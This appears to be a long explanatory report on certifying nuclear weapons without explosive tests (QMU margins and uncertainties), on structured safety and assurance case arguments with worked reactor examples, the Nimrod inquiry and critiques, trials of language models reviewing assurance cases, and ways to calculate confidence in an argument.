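The correlation may be lower in practice. Cooke and colleagues cite Wilson's work on older studies, in which very few experts made errors that were strongly correlated between questions. But those questions also had known answers, and a mechanism that nobody in the field has thought of would mislead everyone at once. Averaging distributions at least avoids wrongly narrowing the interval when ten experts all give the same one, though it cannot add a doubt that none of them had. An organiser can look for such doubts by recruiting from rival schools of thought and neighbouring fields, and by asking each expert which data and models an estimate relies on. If all ten rely on the same experiment, the assessor has only one piece of evidence.

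## Margins and uncertainties in certifying nuclear weapons without nuclear tests

Every year, American nuclear weapons engineers must tell the President whether the country's warheads would still work. Under a moratorium that began in 1992, they cannot carry out nuclear tests, so they combine old test results, new experiments, simulation and expert judgement. Their method is called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). For each way a weapon could fail, they estimate the margin between expected performance and the point of failure, and compare it with their uncertainty about that margin. The figures for real weapons are secret, but the laboratories and several groups of reviewers have described the method in public.

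### What the moratorium removed

Before 1992, confidence in a weapon depended heavily on the judgement of designers with long experience of nuclear testing. The tests also trained the designers who would succeed them. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2006), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, explains why these tests were hard to replace. Engineers can test most parts of a warhead one at a time, but the part that produces the nuclear explosion works as a single whole, in a very short time, at temperatures and pressures that exist nowhere else in nature.

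However, the tests had never established a failure rate for any design, because no design went through enough of them. Even ten successes in a row would have shown, with 95% confidence, only that a design failed less than 26% of the time. The United States carried out about 1,000 tests, but most measured only broad results such as yield, the energy released. Miller (2025), a former director of the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, adds in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* that testers almost never fired a weapon in the way the military would have used it. The moratorium mainly removed a check on judgement, because designers could no longer compare their predictions with the result of an explosion.

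In 1993 the government set up the Stockpile Stewardship Program to maintain confidence in its weapons without nuclear tests. Its staff inspect ageing weapons, reanalyse old tests, simulate explosions on supercomputers and run experiments in which nuclear material never reaches a self-sustaining chain reaction. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, now runs the programme. According to GAO, six of its research campaigns cost $7.6 billion between 2001 and 2005, and almost half of that went to computing and simulation.

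Many outsiders saw little connection between the early research and the problems of particular weapons. In 2001 Livermore and Los Alamos, the two laboratories that design the nuclear explosives, began to develop QMU to make that connection. Their weapons chiefs set it out in a white paper drafted in 2003, *National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (Goodwin and Juzaitis, 2006).

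### From a list of failures to a ratio

Engineers begin by identifying performance gates, the points a system must get past to work. *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues, 2005), a review by the JASON panel of scientific advisers, illustrates this with a petrol engine. A spark above a certain energy ignites the fuel, and a stronger spark adds almost nothing to the energy released. A spark slightly below that threshold may release none. Engineers call this sudden drop a cliff. Ordinary formulas for combining errors work when the output changes roughly in proportion to each input, as the fuel temperature did in the reactor simulation. They fail near a cliff, so engineers try to establish how far from it the system operates.

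Experts list the gates by working through the sequence of events in a successful explosion. Los Alamos starts from the stages of operation and asks what each must achieve. Livermore starts from what could go wrong, such as corrosion or a change in manufacturing. Both approaches depend on the experts' judgement of which failures are credible, and they cannot calculate a margin for a failure they have not thought of.

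The threshold is the value at which the system only just works. It depends partly on what people decide counts as working, such as how much energy the engine must release. The weapons laboratories estimate thresholds from simulations, old tests, non-nuclear experiments and expert judgement. The National Academies' *Overview*, the opening chapter of a 2009 review requested by Congress, notes that testers rarely fired weapons near a threshold, so evidence is scarce where engineers most need it. QMU also requires thresholds that someone can measure or calculate, and it is unclear whether advanced AI has any.

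The margin M is the gap between the threshold and the lowest performance that engineers expect in normal operation. Most of the figures come from simulations. The people who run them adjust certain parameters until the results match old tests, and they decide which tests to match and which settings are reasonable.

The uncertainty U covers possible errors in the threshold and the expected performance. Analysts estimate much of it by varying the simulation's inputs and validating its results, as in the reactor example. Experts choose the plausible range for each input and allow for effects the simulation leaves out.

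Assessors then divide M by U. Goodwin and Juzaitis want this ratio to be significantly above 1 for every critical item, but GAO notes that they don't define "significantly". The National Academies' *QMU and the RRW Program* gives a goal of about 3 or more for a proposed new warhead. Eardley and colleagues report ratios between 2 and 10 for most of the failure modes they were shown. Their formula subtracts U from M before dividing by U, so if the reported ratios follow it, M/U is between 3 and 11 for those failure modes.

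When a ratio is too low, managers can pay for a larger margin or for research that reduces the uncertainty. Eardley and colleagues describe a component whose ratio was unsatisfactory. Engineers planned a design change that would greatly improve that ratio but slightly lower another component's. The National Academies' *QMU and the Annual Assessment Review* reports that a QMU analysis led Los Alamos to make two design changes to a missile warhead. QMU also helped the laboratory close a nine-year-old investigation.

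### Two ways to combine uncertainties

Suppose an emergency pump must deliver at least 100 litres of water a second to a reactor. With less, the water boils away faster than it arrives and the fuel overheats. Nobody can test the pump in a real accident, but engineers expect it to deliver 130 litres a second, so the margin, M, is 30. The simulation behind this estimate could be wrong by 12. Tests on similar pumps leave an uncertainty of 5. Experts add 9 for effects that neither the simulation nor the tests cover, such as debris in the water.

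If the engineers combine these by the root sum of squares,

U = √(12² + 5² + 9²) ≈ 15.8, and M/U = 30/15.8 ≈ 1.9.

If they simply add them,

U = 12 + 5 + 9 = 26, and M/U = 30/26 ≈ 1.15.

The root sum of squares is appropriate if the three errors are independent, since they are then unlikely all to be large and harmful at once. Adding them allows for exactly that case. The truth may lie in between. If the experts chose their figure of 9 after studying the simulation, whatever is wrong with the simulation has probably misled them too. Should those two errors always occur together, with the test error still independent,

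U = √((12 + 9)² + 5²) ≈ 21.6, and M/U ≈ 1.4.

All three calculations use the same evidence about the pump, but an assessor who demands a ratio of 1.5 would accept the pump only under the root sum of squares. To reach a ratio of 3, the engineers would need a pump that they expect to deliver 147 litres a second if they combine the uncertainties by the root sum of squares, or 178 if they add them. Goodwin and Juzaitis add them. Eardley and colleagues call the root sum of squares customary for independent errors and addition more conservative.

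The calculation also helps the engineers decide where to spend money. Under the root sum of squares, eliminating the test uncertainty would raise the ratio only from 1.9 to 2.0. Either halving the simulation uncertainty or installing a pump that delivers 10 litres a second more would raise it to 2.5. But Eardley and colleagues warn against treating margins and uncertainties separately, because a change that increases the margin may also make the system less familiar. If the larger pump added an uncertainty of 10, the ratio would be only 2.1. The pump might also draw more power than the emergency generator can supply, which would reduce the margin at a different gate.

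### Why M/U is not a probability

The chance that the pump will fail depends on what the engineers mean by an uncertainty of 15.8 and on how the possible errors are distributed, so a ratio of 1.9 does not give it by itself.

| Meaning of U = 15.8 | Chance that the pump delivers less than 100 litres a second |
|---|---|
| The largest possible error | 0 |
| Two standard deviations of a bell curve | 0.007% |
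| One standard deviation of a bell curve | 2.9% |
| One standard deviation of a distribution of unknown shape | Up to 22% |

Eardley and colleagues say there are too few data on nuclear explosives to determine the shape of the distribution. According to the National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology*, the laboratories try to make the uncertainty, U, cover the whole range of possible error. They want the margin, M, to be well above U because they accept that U may not cover that whole range.

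Even a correct probability can mix aleatory and epistemic uncertainty, as the one-in-a-thousand figure for the reactor did. The National Academies use two imaginary types of weapon to show why the difference matters. In the first type, loose manufacturing causes 10% of devices to fail. In the second, there is a 10% chance that engineers have misjudged a property of the material, in which case every device fails. Using two devices of the first type raises the chance that at least one works from 90% to 99%, but with the second type the chance stays at 90% however many are used. The National Academies therefore recommended that the laboratories consider stating how likely they think each possible failure rate is, as analysts of nuclear reactor risks do.

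A weapon must also pass every gate. Suppose a system has ten gates and a 99% chance of passing each. It passes all ten 90% of the time if the outcomes are independent, but 99% of the time if a single mistake would make it fail all of them together. Barely passing one gate may also reduce its margin at the next. In 2004, an advisory council told NNSA that it had seen no method, even in principle, for turning the separate margins into an overall probability of success, according to GAO. Livermore and Los Alamos said they did not attempt to calculate one.

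### What the reviewers found

All three reviews supported QMU. Eardley and colleagues called it "highly promising" but unfinished, and GAO took a similar view a year later. By 2009 the National Academies considered it "sound and valuable", largely because it made the laboratories quantify their uncertainties and showed managers where to spend money.

The list of gates remained incomplete. In 2005 Eardley and colleagues urged the laboratories to identify every failure mode by the same formal process for all weapons. The National Academies found that the 2007 assessment still applied QMU to only one performance measure per warhead, the one the laboratories assumed was most important. A representative of Sandia, the laboratory responsible for most of the non-nuclear parts, told the Academies that its work was "one percent QMU-ized". A good ratio at one gate is no evidence about the others. The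 Academies also warned that applying QMU blindly could make engineers more likely to miss other failure modes.

The laboratories also defined their terms differently, as the National Academies' *Comparison and Contrast of the Use of QMU* shows.

| | Los Alamos | Livermore | Sandia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of U | Two standard deviations | One standard deviation | One standard deviation |
| Source of U | Calculations, expert judgement or both | Calculations, expert judgement or both | Statistics from observations |

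If the pump's 15.8 is one standard deviation, Livermore would report a ratio of 1.9 and Los Alamos would report 0.95, which is below the minimum of 1. One of the two laboratories also set a key threshold at 80% of full yield, and the other set it at 90%. The National Academies welcomed different methods, because a disagreement between them can expose a mistake, but wanted common definitions. GAO found that Sandia had been largely excluded from the discussions. Officials at the design laboratories thought that Sandia could test its parts often enough to rely on ordinary statistics. Sandia replied that it could not afford enough tests and could not expose its parts to a nuclear explosion.

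Nobody had found a satisfactory way to combine the uncertainties. Livermore officials told GAO that their rule for combining them had limited scientific support. The National Academies found that analysts did not in practice estimate the errors caused by dividing a simulation into cells. If a coarse simulation disagreed with an old test, the analysts might attribute to the simulation's physics an error that smaller cells would have removed. They often treated every value of an uncertain input within a chosen range as equally likely, so the spread of their results partly reflected the range they had chosen.

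Judgement affected every stage, but the laboratories kept poor records of how they used it. In 2009 the laboratories and NNSA were still drafting guidance on how to carry out QMU, and the National Academies said it was urgent to finish it. The Academies wanted the laboratories to show how far each result depended on judgement, though they did not expect formulas to replace the experts. Eardley and colleagues met laboratory staff who feared that QMU would make expert judgement wither, and young designers who feared an endless search for precise answers to badly posed questions.

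Eardley and colleagues suggested checking the experts' judgement by having a historian from outside the weapons programme count the past tests that had surprised their planners. After informal conversations, Eardley's group guessed that there had been about 24 surprises in nearly 1,200 tests, or 2%. On GAO's count of about 1,000 tests, 24 surprises would be 2.4%. This record is an imperfect guide to present judgements, because some of the tests deliberately explored uncertain designs, while today's experts mostly assess familiar ones but never see the outcome.

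GAO also criticised NNSA's management. NNSA's plans did not bring together the research that QMU needed, its milestones were unclear, it did not formally require yearly technical reviews, and it could not show how it measured progress. One document gave 2010 as the completion date while another implied 2014, and officials could not explain how they had worked out that QMU was 10% complete. NNSA agreed that it needed better planning but objected that QMU was already working and that GAO had given it too little credit.

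### The annual letters

The results inform a yearly decision about whether the United States needs to resume testing. President Clinton introduced the requirement in 1995, and it is now federal law (*50 U.S.C. § 2525*). The head of each weapons laboratory and the commander of US Strategic Command, which is in charge of nuclear operations, must assess every weapon type for which they are directly responsible.

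The National Academies describe the process as it worked in 2007. Design teams analyse each weapon and colleagues review their work. A red team, including people from the other laboratories and from outside, then looks for mistakes. Goodwin and Juzaitis stress that a red team can run its own calculations and pursue its own suspicions, whereas ordinary reviewers only comment on what they receive. The laboratory director then writes to the Secretary of Energy, summarising the findings and giving a view on whether a nuclear test is necessary and whether the tools for assessing weapons are adequate. Strategic Command's advisers report separately to its commander, who reports to the Secretary of Defense. Finally, the two secretaries write jointly to the President.

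Eardley and colleagues distinguish reliability, which scientists may be able to express as a number, from the confidence a President needs, which they say is not a number like M/U. Directors therefore have to use judgment, not just QMU, to decide whether a set of ratios, test results and unresolved problems justifies saying that no test is necessary.

Strategic Command's advisers include retired weapon designers, so the two lines of advice are not fully independent. The National Academies considered a proposal for assessments by people outside the laboratories. They concluded that outsiders could review the methods but not redo the analysis, because most of the expertise was in the weapons community. The Academies preferred to have the laboratories check one another's work with different simulations.

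### Has confidence grown or drifted?

In *The Case for Resumed Nuclear Testing*, published in September 2025, Mark Schneider argued that American weapons have become less reliable without tests. He compares stewardship to putting an aircraft into service without ever flying it, calls certification "a quasi-political exercise", and says that the laboratories have vested interests. He also claims that even a few tests would be cheaper and more effective than the present programme. Miller quotes his main points in a reply published two months later.

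Miller replies that certification always depended on expert judgement, and that tests were only one contribution to it. He also thinks the questions have become easier. Designers once had to decide whether a new concept would work, but now they mostly ask whether age or replacement parts have changed a design that worked in a test. Supercomputers have also become ten million times as capable. Analysts once had to readjust a simulation for different tests of the same family of designs, but Miller says today's simulations match broad groups of designs, often with little readjustment. Researchers have also solved a puzzle from the 1960s, when simulations made real tests appear to violate the conservation of energy.

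This is good evidence that scientists understand the weapons better than they did in 1992. It is weaker evidence that they can predict behaviour they have never observed, because the people who build the simulations already know the results of the old tests. Miller acknowledges that no single approach to simulation yet reproduces the whole test record. Most of the programme's successes are also secret, so outsiders cannot check them.

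Confidence in the weapons could become less justified as changes to them accumulate. In 2006 NNSA officials told GAO that repeated refurbishment would make performance increasingly uncertain, and they wanted a replacement warhead with larger margins. The National Academies thought that the laboratories could in principle certify such a design without a test if it was close enough to tested ones, preferably between two of them. However, the laboratories had no accepted measure of closeness. Congress refused to fund the replacement in 2008, but the problem remains. Miller writes that the laboratories are starting to consider designs that differ in some details from anything they have tested but remain within a well-tested range. He accepts that stewardship is valid only while such changes have a firm basis in the old tests and the margins are sufficient.

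Another concern is the loss of people who took part in nuclear tests. Someone who joined a laboratory at 25 in 1992 is now 59. Eardley and colleagues thought that experienced designers understood almost everything about the weapons, at least qualitatively, but expected trouble if those designers retired without passing on all they knew.

The value of a new test depends on the kind of fault suspected. If manufacturing differences cause 10% of weapons of one type to fail, one successful test provides almost no information. Eardley and colleagues doubted that even resumed testing would produce enough data for statistics. But if there is a 10% chance that ageing has disabled every weapon of that type, one successful test on an aged weapon would remove most of the doubt. Testing might also expose a failure mode that nobody had listed. Schneider's comparison with aircraft is strongest on this point,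 since a first flight can reveal a basic mistake even though it provides little evidence about rare failures.

Miller answers that engineers can measure many effects of ageing directly or in scaled-down experiments and compare them with the margin. He says they have so far judged the remaining risk minimal and concluded that a test would not reduce it much. The margins are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether that judgement is right. The public evidence does show that a few tests could not replace stewardship, because engineers would still need simulations and experiments to apply the results to other weapons and conditions.

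On 29 October 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of War, his administration's name for the Pentagon, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, note that the Department of Energy, not the Pentagon, tests the weapons, and that some people thought Trump meant testing missiles, not nuclear explosions. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, interviewed experts who warned that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up.

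In March 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told senators that the government had not decided what any testing programme would look like, and he did not rule out underground explosions. According to The Straits Times' *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests*, he accused Russia and China of testing secretly, which both deny, and said this put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage".

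On 13 May Energy Secretary Chris Wright told the Senate that the laboratory directors and the commander of Strategic Command had again certified the weapons as reliable. *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing*, a report by the Russian state news agency TASS, quotes him as adding that the President might want a test for "other reasons". Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, said at the same hearing that his agency conducts more than a thousand non-explosive tests a year and that the decision on explosive testing belongs to the President. TASS reports that Williams himself opposes resuming nuclear explosions.

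## Building the argument and looking for its flaws

Tests, simulations, expert panels and margins produce results in different forms, and someone has to say what each result implies and how the implications combine. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin named the parts of an inference from data to a claim. Suppose engineers claim that a reactor's protection software fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. Their data are 4,600 simulated demands without a failure. The warrant, which connects the data to the claim, is that software with a failure rate of one in 1,000 or worse would have at most a 1% chance of handling that many demands without a failure. The backing is the mathematics that supports the warrant. The qualifier is the phrase "with 99% confidence", which limits how strongly the claim is made. A rebuttal is a circumstance in which the inference fails,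 for example that the simulated demands are unlike real ones.

### One fragment in two notations

Engineers usually draw the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. The fragment below is invented and reuses figures from the earlier reactor examples. Its top claim is that an emergency at the reactor will not overheat the fuel. The next step divides this into three things that have to go right: the computers order a shutdown, the control rods drop, and the fuel survives the delay before the rods drop. A side-claim is that nothing else has to go right.

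| Lower claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The computers fail to order a shutdown on fewer than one demand in 1,000 | Test: 4,600 simulated demands without a failure |
| The fuel stays below 1,200 °C even if the rods drop late | Simulation: a predicted peak of 1,000 °C, with a standard deviation of 65 degrees |
| The rods drop even during a strong earthquake | Judgement: five specialists put the chance that they jam at 1 in 10,000 |

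*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) as the most used graphical notation. In GSN, each claim is a "goal" in a rectangle, the step that divides the top claim is a "strategy" in a parallelogram, and each piece of evidence is a "solution" in a circle. Engineers can record the side-claim next to the strategy as an assumption or a justification. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) has the same structure but uses the plainer names "claim", "argument" and "evidence". In the version that Bloomfield and Rushby use, the side-claim needs its own support, like any other claim.

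The side-claim is easy to leave out because the three lower claims look convincing without it. Including it makes the step deductive, so if the three lower claims and the side-claim are all true, the top claim must be true. A reviewer who doubts the top claim then has to find fault with one of those four statements.

### Raising and settling doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, requires engineers to be confident that the top claim is true and that no overlooked or unresolved doubt would change their minds. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) allow a reviewer to attach a doubt, even one as vague as "I think there's something missing here", to any part of the diagram. The affected claim then counts as unsupported, as does every claim that depends on it, up to the top claim. The engineers must either dismiss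 the doubt or restate it as a specific defeater and build a smaller argument that confirms or refutes it.

Suppose a reviewer doubts the side-claim in the reactor fragment. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the control rods stop the chain reaction, and pumps have to remove that heat. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically after an earthquake, but a tsunami then cut the power to their cooling systems and the fuel melted. The reviewer is right, so the engineers "sustain" the defeater and repair the argument. They add a fourth lower claim, that an emergency pump delivers enough water, and support it with evidence. If the reactor has no adequate pump, they also have to change the reactor. The old defeater stays in the file as a comment so that later reviewers can see the flaw and its repair.

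Engineers can also accept a sustained defeater as a residual risk if they judge it insignificant. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the method to AI, states that a case is incomplete until its authors have dismissed each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. GSN has an extension for recording challenges, but experts must judge how those challenges affect the rest of the argument.

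Bloomfield and colleagues mark a challenged claim as unsupported rather than false, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. For example, even if the computers missed one demand in 500, a backup system might still protect the fuel.

They also ask how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Software that fails once in 10,000 demands has a 63% chance of completing 4,600 demands without a failure, compared with 1% for software that fails once in 1,000, so the test distinguishes the two well. A test of 100 demands would barely distinguish them, since the chances would be 99% and 90%.

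The supporting software treats every step as sound until someone attaches a defeater. A diagram with no open doubts may therefore mean either that the engineers answered every doubt raised or that nobody looked for any.

### Attacking the evidence

An older approach starts from the doubts. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein argued in *Eliminative Induction* (2013) that a successful test supports a claim only once someone has identified which reason for doubt it removes. They call these reasons defeaters and distinguish three kinds. A rebutting defeater is a counterexample to the claim, an undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, and an undercutting defeater is a reason the conclusion may not follow even if the evidence is sound.

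A reviewer could undercut the test evidence in the reactor fragment by pointing out that all 4,600 simulated demands were pump failures, whereas some real emergencies are pipe breaks. The engineers can answer this by simulating 4,600 pipe breaks, which would take another sixteen days. If the software handles them all, the claim holds with 99% confidence whatever the mix of the two emergencies.

Another undercutting defeater is that the engineers checked the simulation only up to 800 °C, too cool for the reaction between the fuel's casing and steam. To answer this, they would have to heat rods with the real casing in steam, up to the 1,200 °C limit. Suppose these tests show that the simulation's typical error is 90 degrees instead of 60. The standard deviation of the prediction then rises from 65 to 93 degrees, and the chance of exceeding the limit rises from about one in 1,000 to about one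 in 60. The defeater is now sustained, and the operator may have to run the reactor at lower power.

The judgement about the rods is open to an undermining defeater because all five specialists took their figure from the same experiment, in which engineers shook newly made rod guides. The guides in this reactor are 30 years old. The best answer would be to repeat the experiment with old guides. If none are available, the operator might accept the doubt as a residual risk. For example, if such an earthquake happens once in 10,000 years and the rods jam in one of every ten earthquakes like it, they will jam once in 100,000 years on average. But "one in ten" is also a judgement, so a reviewer can challenge it.

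This could go on forever. Goodenough and colleagues stop when they think that no further doubt is credible, and then count the doubts they have removed. Their example is the claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. An expert review found no ambiguities, and usage logs showed no errors. They list six doubts:

- the experts may have reviewed an old design
- the review may have been poor
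- the logs may be inaccurate
- there may have been too few trials
- the users may have been unusual
- the conditions may have been unusual

In the example, engineers have removed the first four doubts, so confidence in the claim is "4 out of 6". Goodenough and colleagues warn that this is not a fraction or a probability, and that the two remaining doubts matter more than the total.

The count is also easy to manipulate. A team that adds ten trivial doubts and refutes them all can report "14 out of 16" without learning anything about the users or the conditions. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns against "confidence-inflating" defeaters and recommends recording why the team included or dismissed each doubt, what it assumed and how serious the doubt could be.

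### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Helmand province in Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. It had just refuelled in the air. Fuel had leaked onto a pipe at about 400 degrees in the lower fuselage, which had no automatic system to put out the fire and which the crew could not reach. Eighteen months earlier, the Ministry of Defence and its contractors had concluded in a safety case that the aircraft was safe.

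The government published Charles Haddon-Cave's independent review in October 2009. Its summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the danger to three design changes. In about 1969 the manufacturer fitted the duct that carried hot air between the engines. A cooling system added in about 1979 extended the hot pipework, and a permanent refuelling system followed in about 1989. In November 2004, while the team was still writing the safety case, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, which the review said should have been a "wake up call".

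The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. The manufacturer's successor, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases and a ministry team the third, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser. The review called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish", and concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

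According to a passage quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, most of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed. By Littlewood and Strigini's reasoning, an observer who knows only that a system has run for 30 years without a failure should give it only an even chance of running for another 30. That estimate also assumes that the system and its use stay the same, but the Nimrod had aged, been fitted with a refuelling system and begun to fly more often in war zones.

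*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes how the process failed to correct this assumption. The engineers and aircrew at the Nimrod's home base took no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed. Officials signed off the supposedly complete document during a PowerPoint presentation, although about 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, had not been properly resolved. The document did not address the lack of fire suppression where fuel and hot pipes lay close together.

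Under Assurance 2.0, a single open hazard would have left the top claim unsupported, so nobody could have called the case complete. But a team that already believed the aircraft was safe could have dismissed the open hazards or accepted them as residual risks. The team would also have needed someone who knew where the fuel leaked, and the people who knew worked at the base.

Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. They were long and obscure, gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and described old aircraft as designed rather than in their current condition. He had seen GSN diagrams yards long, and warned that complexity gives false comfort. He still considered safety cases "invaluable" and recommended that the armed forces keep them, but write them in-house, make them much shorter and give front-line staff a major role. He also wanted to rename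 them "Risk Cases", because their purpose was to manage risk rather than assume safety.

### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a more basic criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to seek evidence for what one already believes and explain away evidence against it. An engineer asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. The engineers who assessed the damage to Columbia did something similar when they found reasons to discount an equation that predicted a serious hole.

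Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Peter Wilkinson's *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* questions this "bold statement". The comparison is weak evidence against safety cases, because drilling for oil at sea is dangerous under any form of regulation. A fairer test would compare similar platforms with and without safety cases, or the same platforms before and after safety cases were introduced.

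The objection about bias is harder to answer. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases as resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but they consider confirmation bias a credible risk. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, goes further and says researchers have shown that writing a safety case without confirmation bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible.

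Bloomfield and colleagues reply that developers should deliberately raise doubts about their own case and investigate them vigorously. The software company BlackBerry QNX tries to use the bias by asking the engineer who writes the case to argue that the system is unsafe. Its paper *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* reports that this exposed weaknesses in its arguments, though the company is describing its own method. The idea is sensible, since an engineer looking for danger is more likely to notice it.

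Independent review is the other safeguard, since people outside the project have less reason to want a favourable answer. The Nimrod case had an independent adviser and still failed, so formal independence is not enough. Reviewers also need knowledge of how people use the system, time to investigate and the power to stop the approval. The red teams that assess American nuclear weapons come closer to meeting these requirements, because they can investigate for themselves.

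### Do assurance cases improve decisions?

Researchers could test this directly. They would give two groups of assessors the same evidence about systems already known to be flawed or sound, but present it as a structured argument to only one group. They could then compare how many flawed systems each group approved and how many sound ones it rejected.

Such trials are scarce. Hobbs ran an experiment on whether the choice of notation affects the structure of an argument, but it did not test whether anyone then makes a better decision. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) studied the views of people who work with the method, and they may be wrong about its effects.

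Much of the remaining evidence comes from accidents, which give a one-sided picture. A disaster like the loss of the Nimrod leads to a public inquiry into the safety case, but an accident that a good safety case prevented leaves little record. Wilkinson's oil operator, who found missing shutdown valves while preparing a case, is an example of the second kind, but might also have found them through an ordinary hazard analysis. The evidence shows that a safety case can expose a hazard and a bad one can conceal it, but not how often each happens.

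### Language models as reviewers

A large assurance case can run to more than 500 pages, so researchers have tried using language models to review them. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review four assurance cases on four criteria, including correct use of the notation and flaws in the argument. They used three styles of instruction and ran each combination five times, producing 960 reviews.

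The models' average ratings were similar, between 2.5 and 3.75 on a scale from 1 (completely correct) to 5 (completely incorrect), but the models disagreed about individual cases. Their agreement ranged from −0.16 to 0.15 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

One of the researchers then graded the reviews, again from 1 (best) to 5. The averages ranged from 3.59 for GPT-4o with basic instructions to 1.95 for DeepSeek-R1 with detailed instructions and a worked example. The models did less well at looking for flaws in the argument, the task that matters most here, and none scored better than 2.7 for usefulness on it.

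Four language models reviewed a safety case for a pump that delivers painkillers, with mixed results. DeepSeek-R1 flagged that the claim "Overinfusion is mitigated" had no evidence beneath it. Gemini flagged the same gap but also wrongly flagged a claim with the same label that did have evidence. All four models missed some unsupported claims.

Yu and colleagues had no agreed list of the flaws in each case, so they could not calculate what share the models found. The results also do not show what current models can do, because all four models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025. A better trial would plant known flaws in sound cases, then count how many a model finds and how many false alarms it raises.

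Models may be more useful for suggesting doubts than for passing judgement, and *CoDefeater* (2024) tested them in this role on two case studies. Engineers lose some time discarding bad suggestions, but a good one may reveal a hazard that nobody had considered. However, engineers may search less carefully once a model has produced a long list, and so miss whatever the model missed.

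## Calculating confidence in a whole argument

The repaired reactor argument needs five statements to be true: the computers order a shutdown, the control rods drop, the fuel survives the delay, the emergency pump delivers enough water, and nothing else has to go right. Suppose the engineers are 95% confident in each. If the five are independent, their confidence in the top claim is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77.

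If they don't know how the statements depend on each other, they can add up the chances of each being false instead. With five statements at 5% each, the chance that at least one is false is at most 25%, so confidence in the top claim is at least 75%. It is exactly 75% only if no two statements are ever false together. If one mistake would make all five false, confidence is 95%.

With five claims, assuming independence adds only about two percentage points to the guaranteed minimum. With 20 claims at 95%, assuming independence gives 36% confidence in the top claim, while the guaranteed minimum is zero. To guarantee 95% confidence in the top claim, the engineers would need 99% confidence in each of five claims, or 99.75% in each of 20.

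Bloomfield and Rushby once recommended both calculations for general use, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applied the sum of doubts to AI. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they no longer recommend either for general use, because both give the top claim of a large argument very low confidence, almost regardless of how the argument works. In particular, the calculations treat a second line of support for a claim as one more thing that could be false, when it ought to raise confidence.

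### Two lines of support for one claim

Suppose engineers support a claim about the protection software with both a mathematical proof and tests that found no failures. Each has a 10% chance of being flawed, and either would be enough if it were sound. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both lines of support fail is 1%. If all the doubt comes from a flaw they share, such as a mistake in the specification that misled both the testers and the mathematicians, the chance is 10%. If only 2 of each line's 10 percentage points of doubt come from a shared flaw, the chance is about 2.7%, still more than twice what it would be if the flaws were independent.

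The 1% figure also depends on what the engineers mean by 90% confidence. In this example it is the chance that a line of argument is sound. An assessor might instead mean confidence in the claim after seeing the evidence, which includes whatever the assessor believed beforehand. Suppose the assessor starts at 80%, and either line alone would raise this to 90%. Each line then improves the odds from 4 to 1 to 9 to 1, a factor of 2.25. If the lines are independent, both together give

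4 × 2.25 × 2.25 ≈ 20 to 1,

which leaves a doubt of 4.7%. Multiplying the two 10% doubts would in effect count the assessor's initial confidence twice.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network lets engineers represent such dependencies. They draw each uncertain statement as a node, with arrows to the statements that depend on it. They supply a probability for each node without incoming arrows, and a table for every other node showing how its probability depends on the nodes whose arrows point to it. When they enter an observation, software uses Bayes' theorem to recalculate the probability of every node.

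Here is an invented network with three nodes. Before testing, the engineers are 80% confident that the protection software is good. They are 90% confident in the checker, a program that marks each test result right or wrong. The third node is a clean run of 4,600 tests, which depends on the other two. For simplicity, good software always produces a clean run. Bad software does so 1% of the time if the checker works, and always if the checker is broken and passes everything. The chance of a clean run is

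0.8 + 0.2 × (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.822.

After a clean run, the engineers' confidence that the software is good is 0.8/0.822, or about 97%. If they had been certain that the checker worked, their confidence would have been 99.75%. The clean run also raises the chance that the checker is broken from 10% to 12%, because a broken checker makes a clean run more likely.

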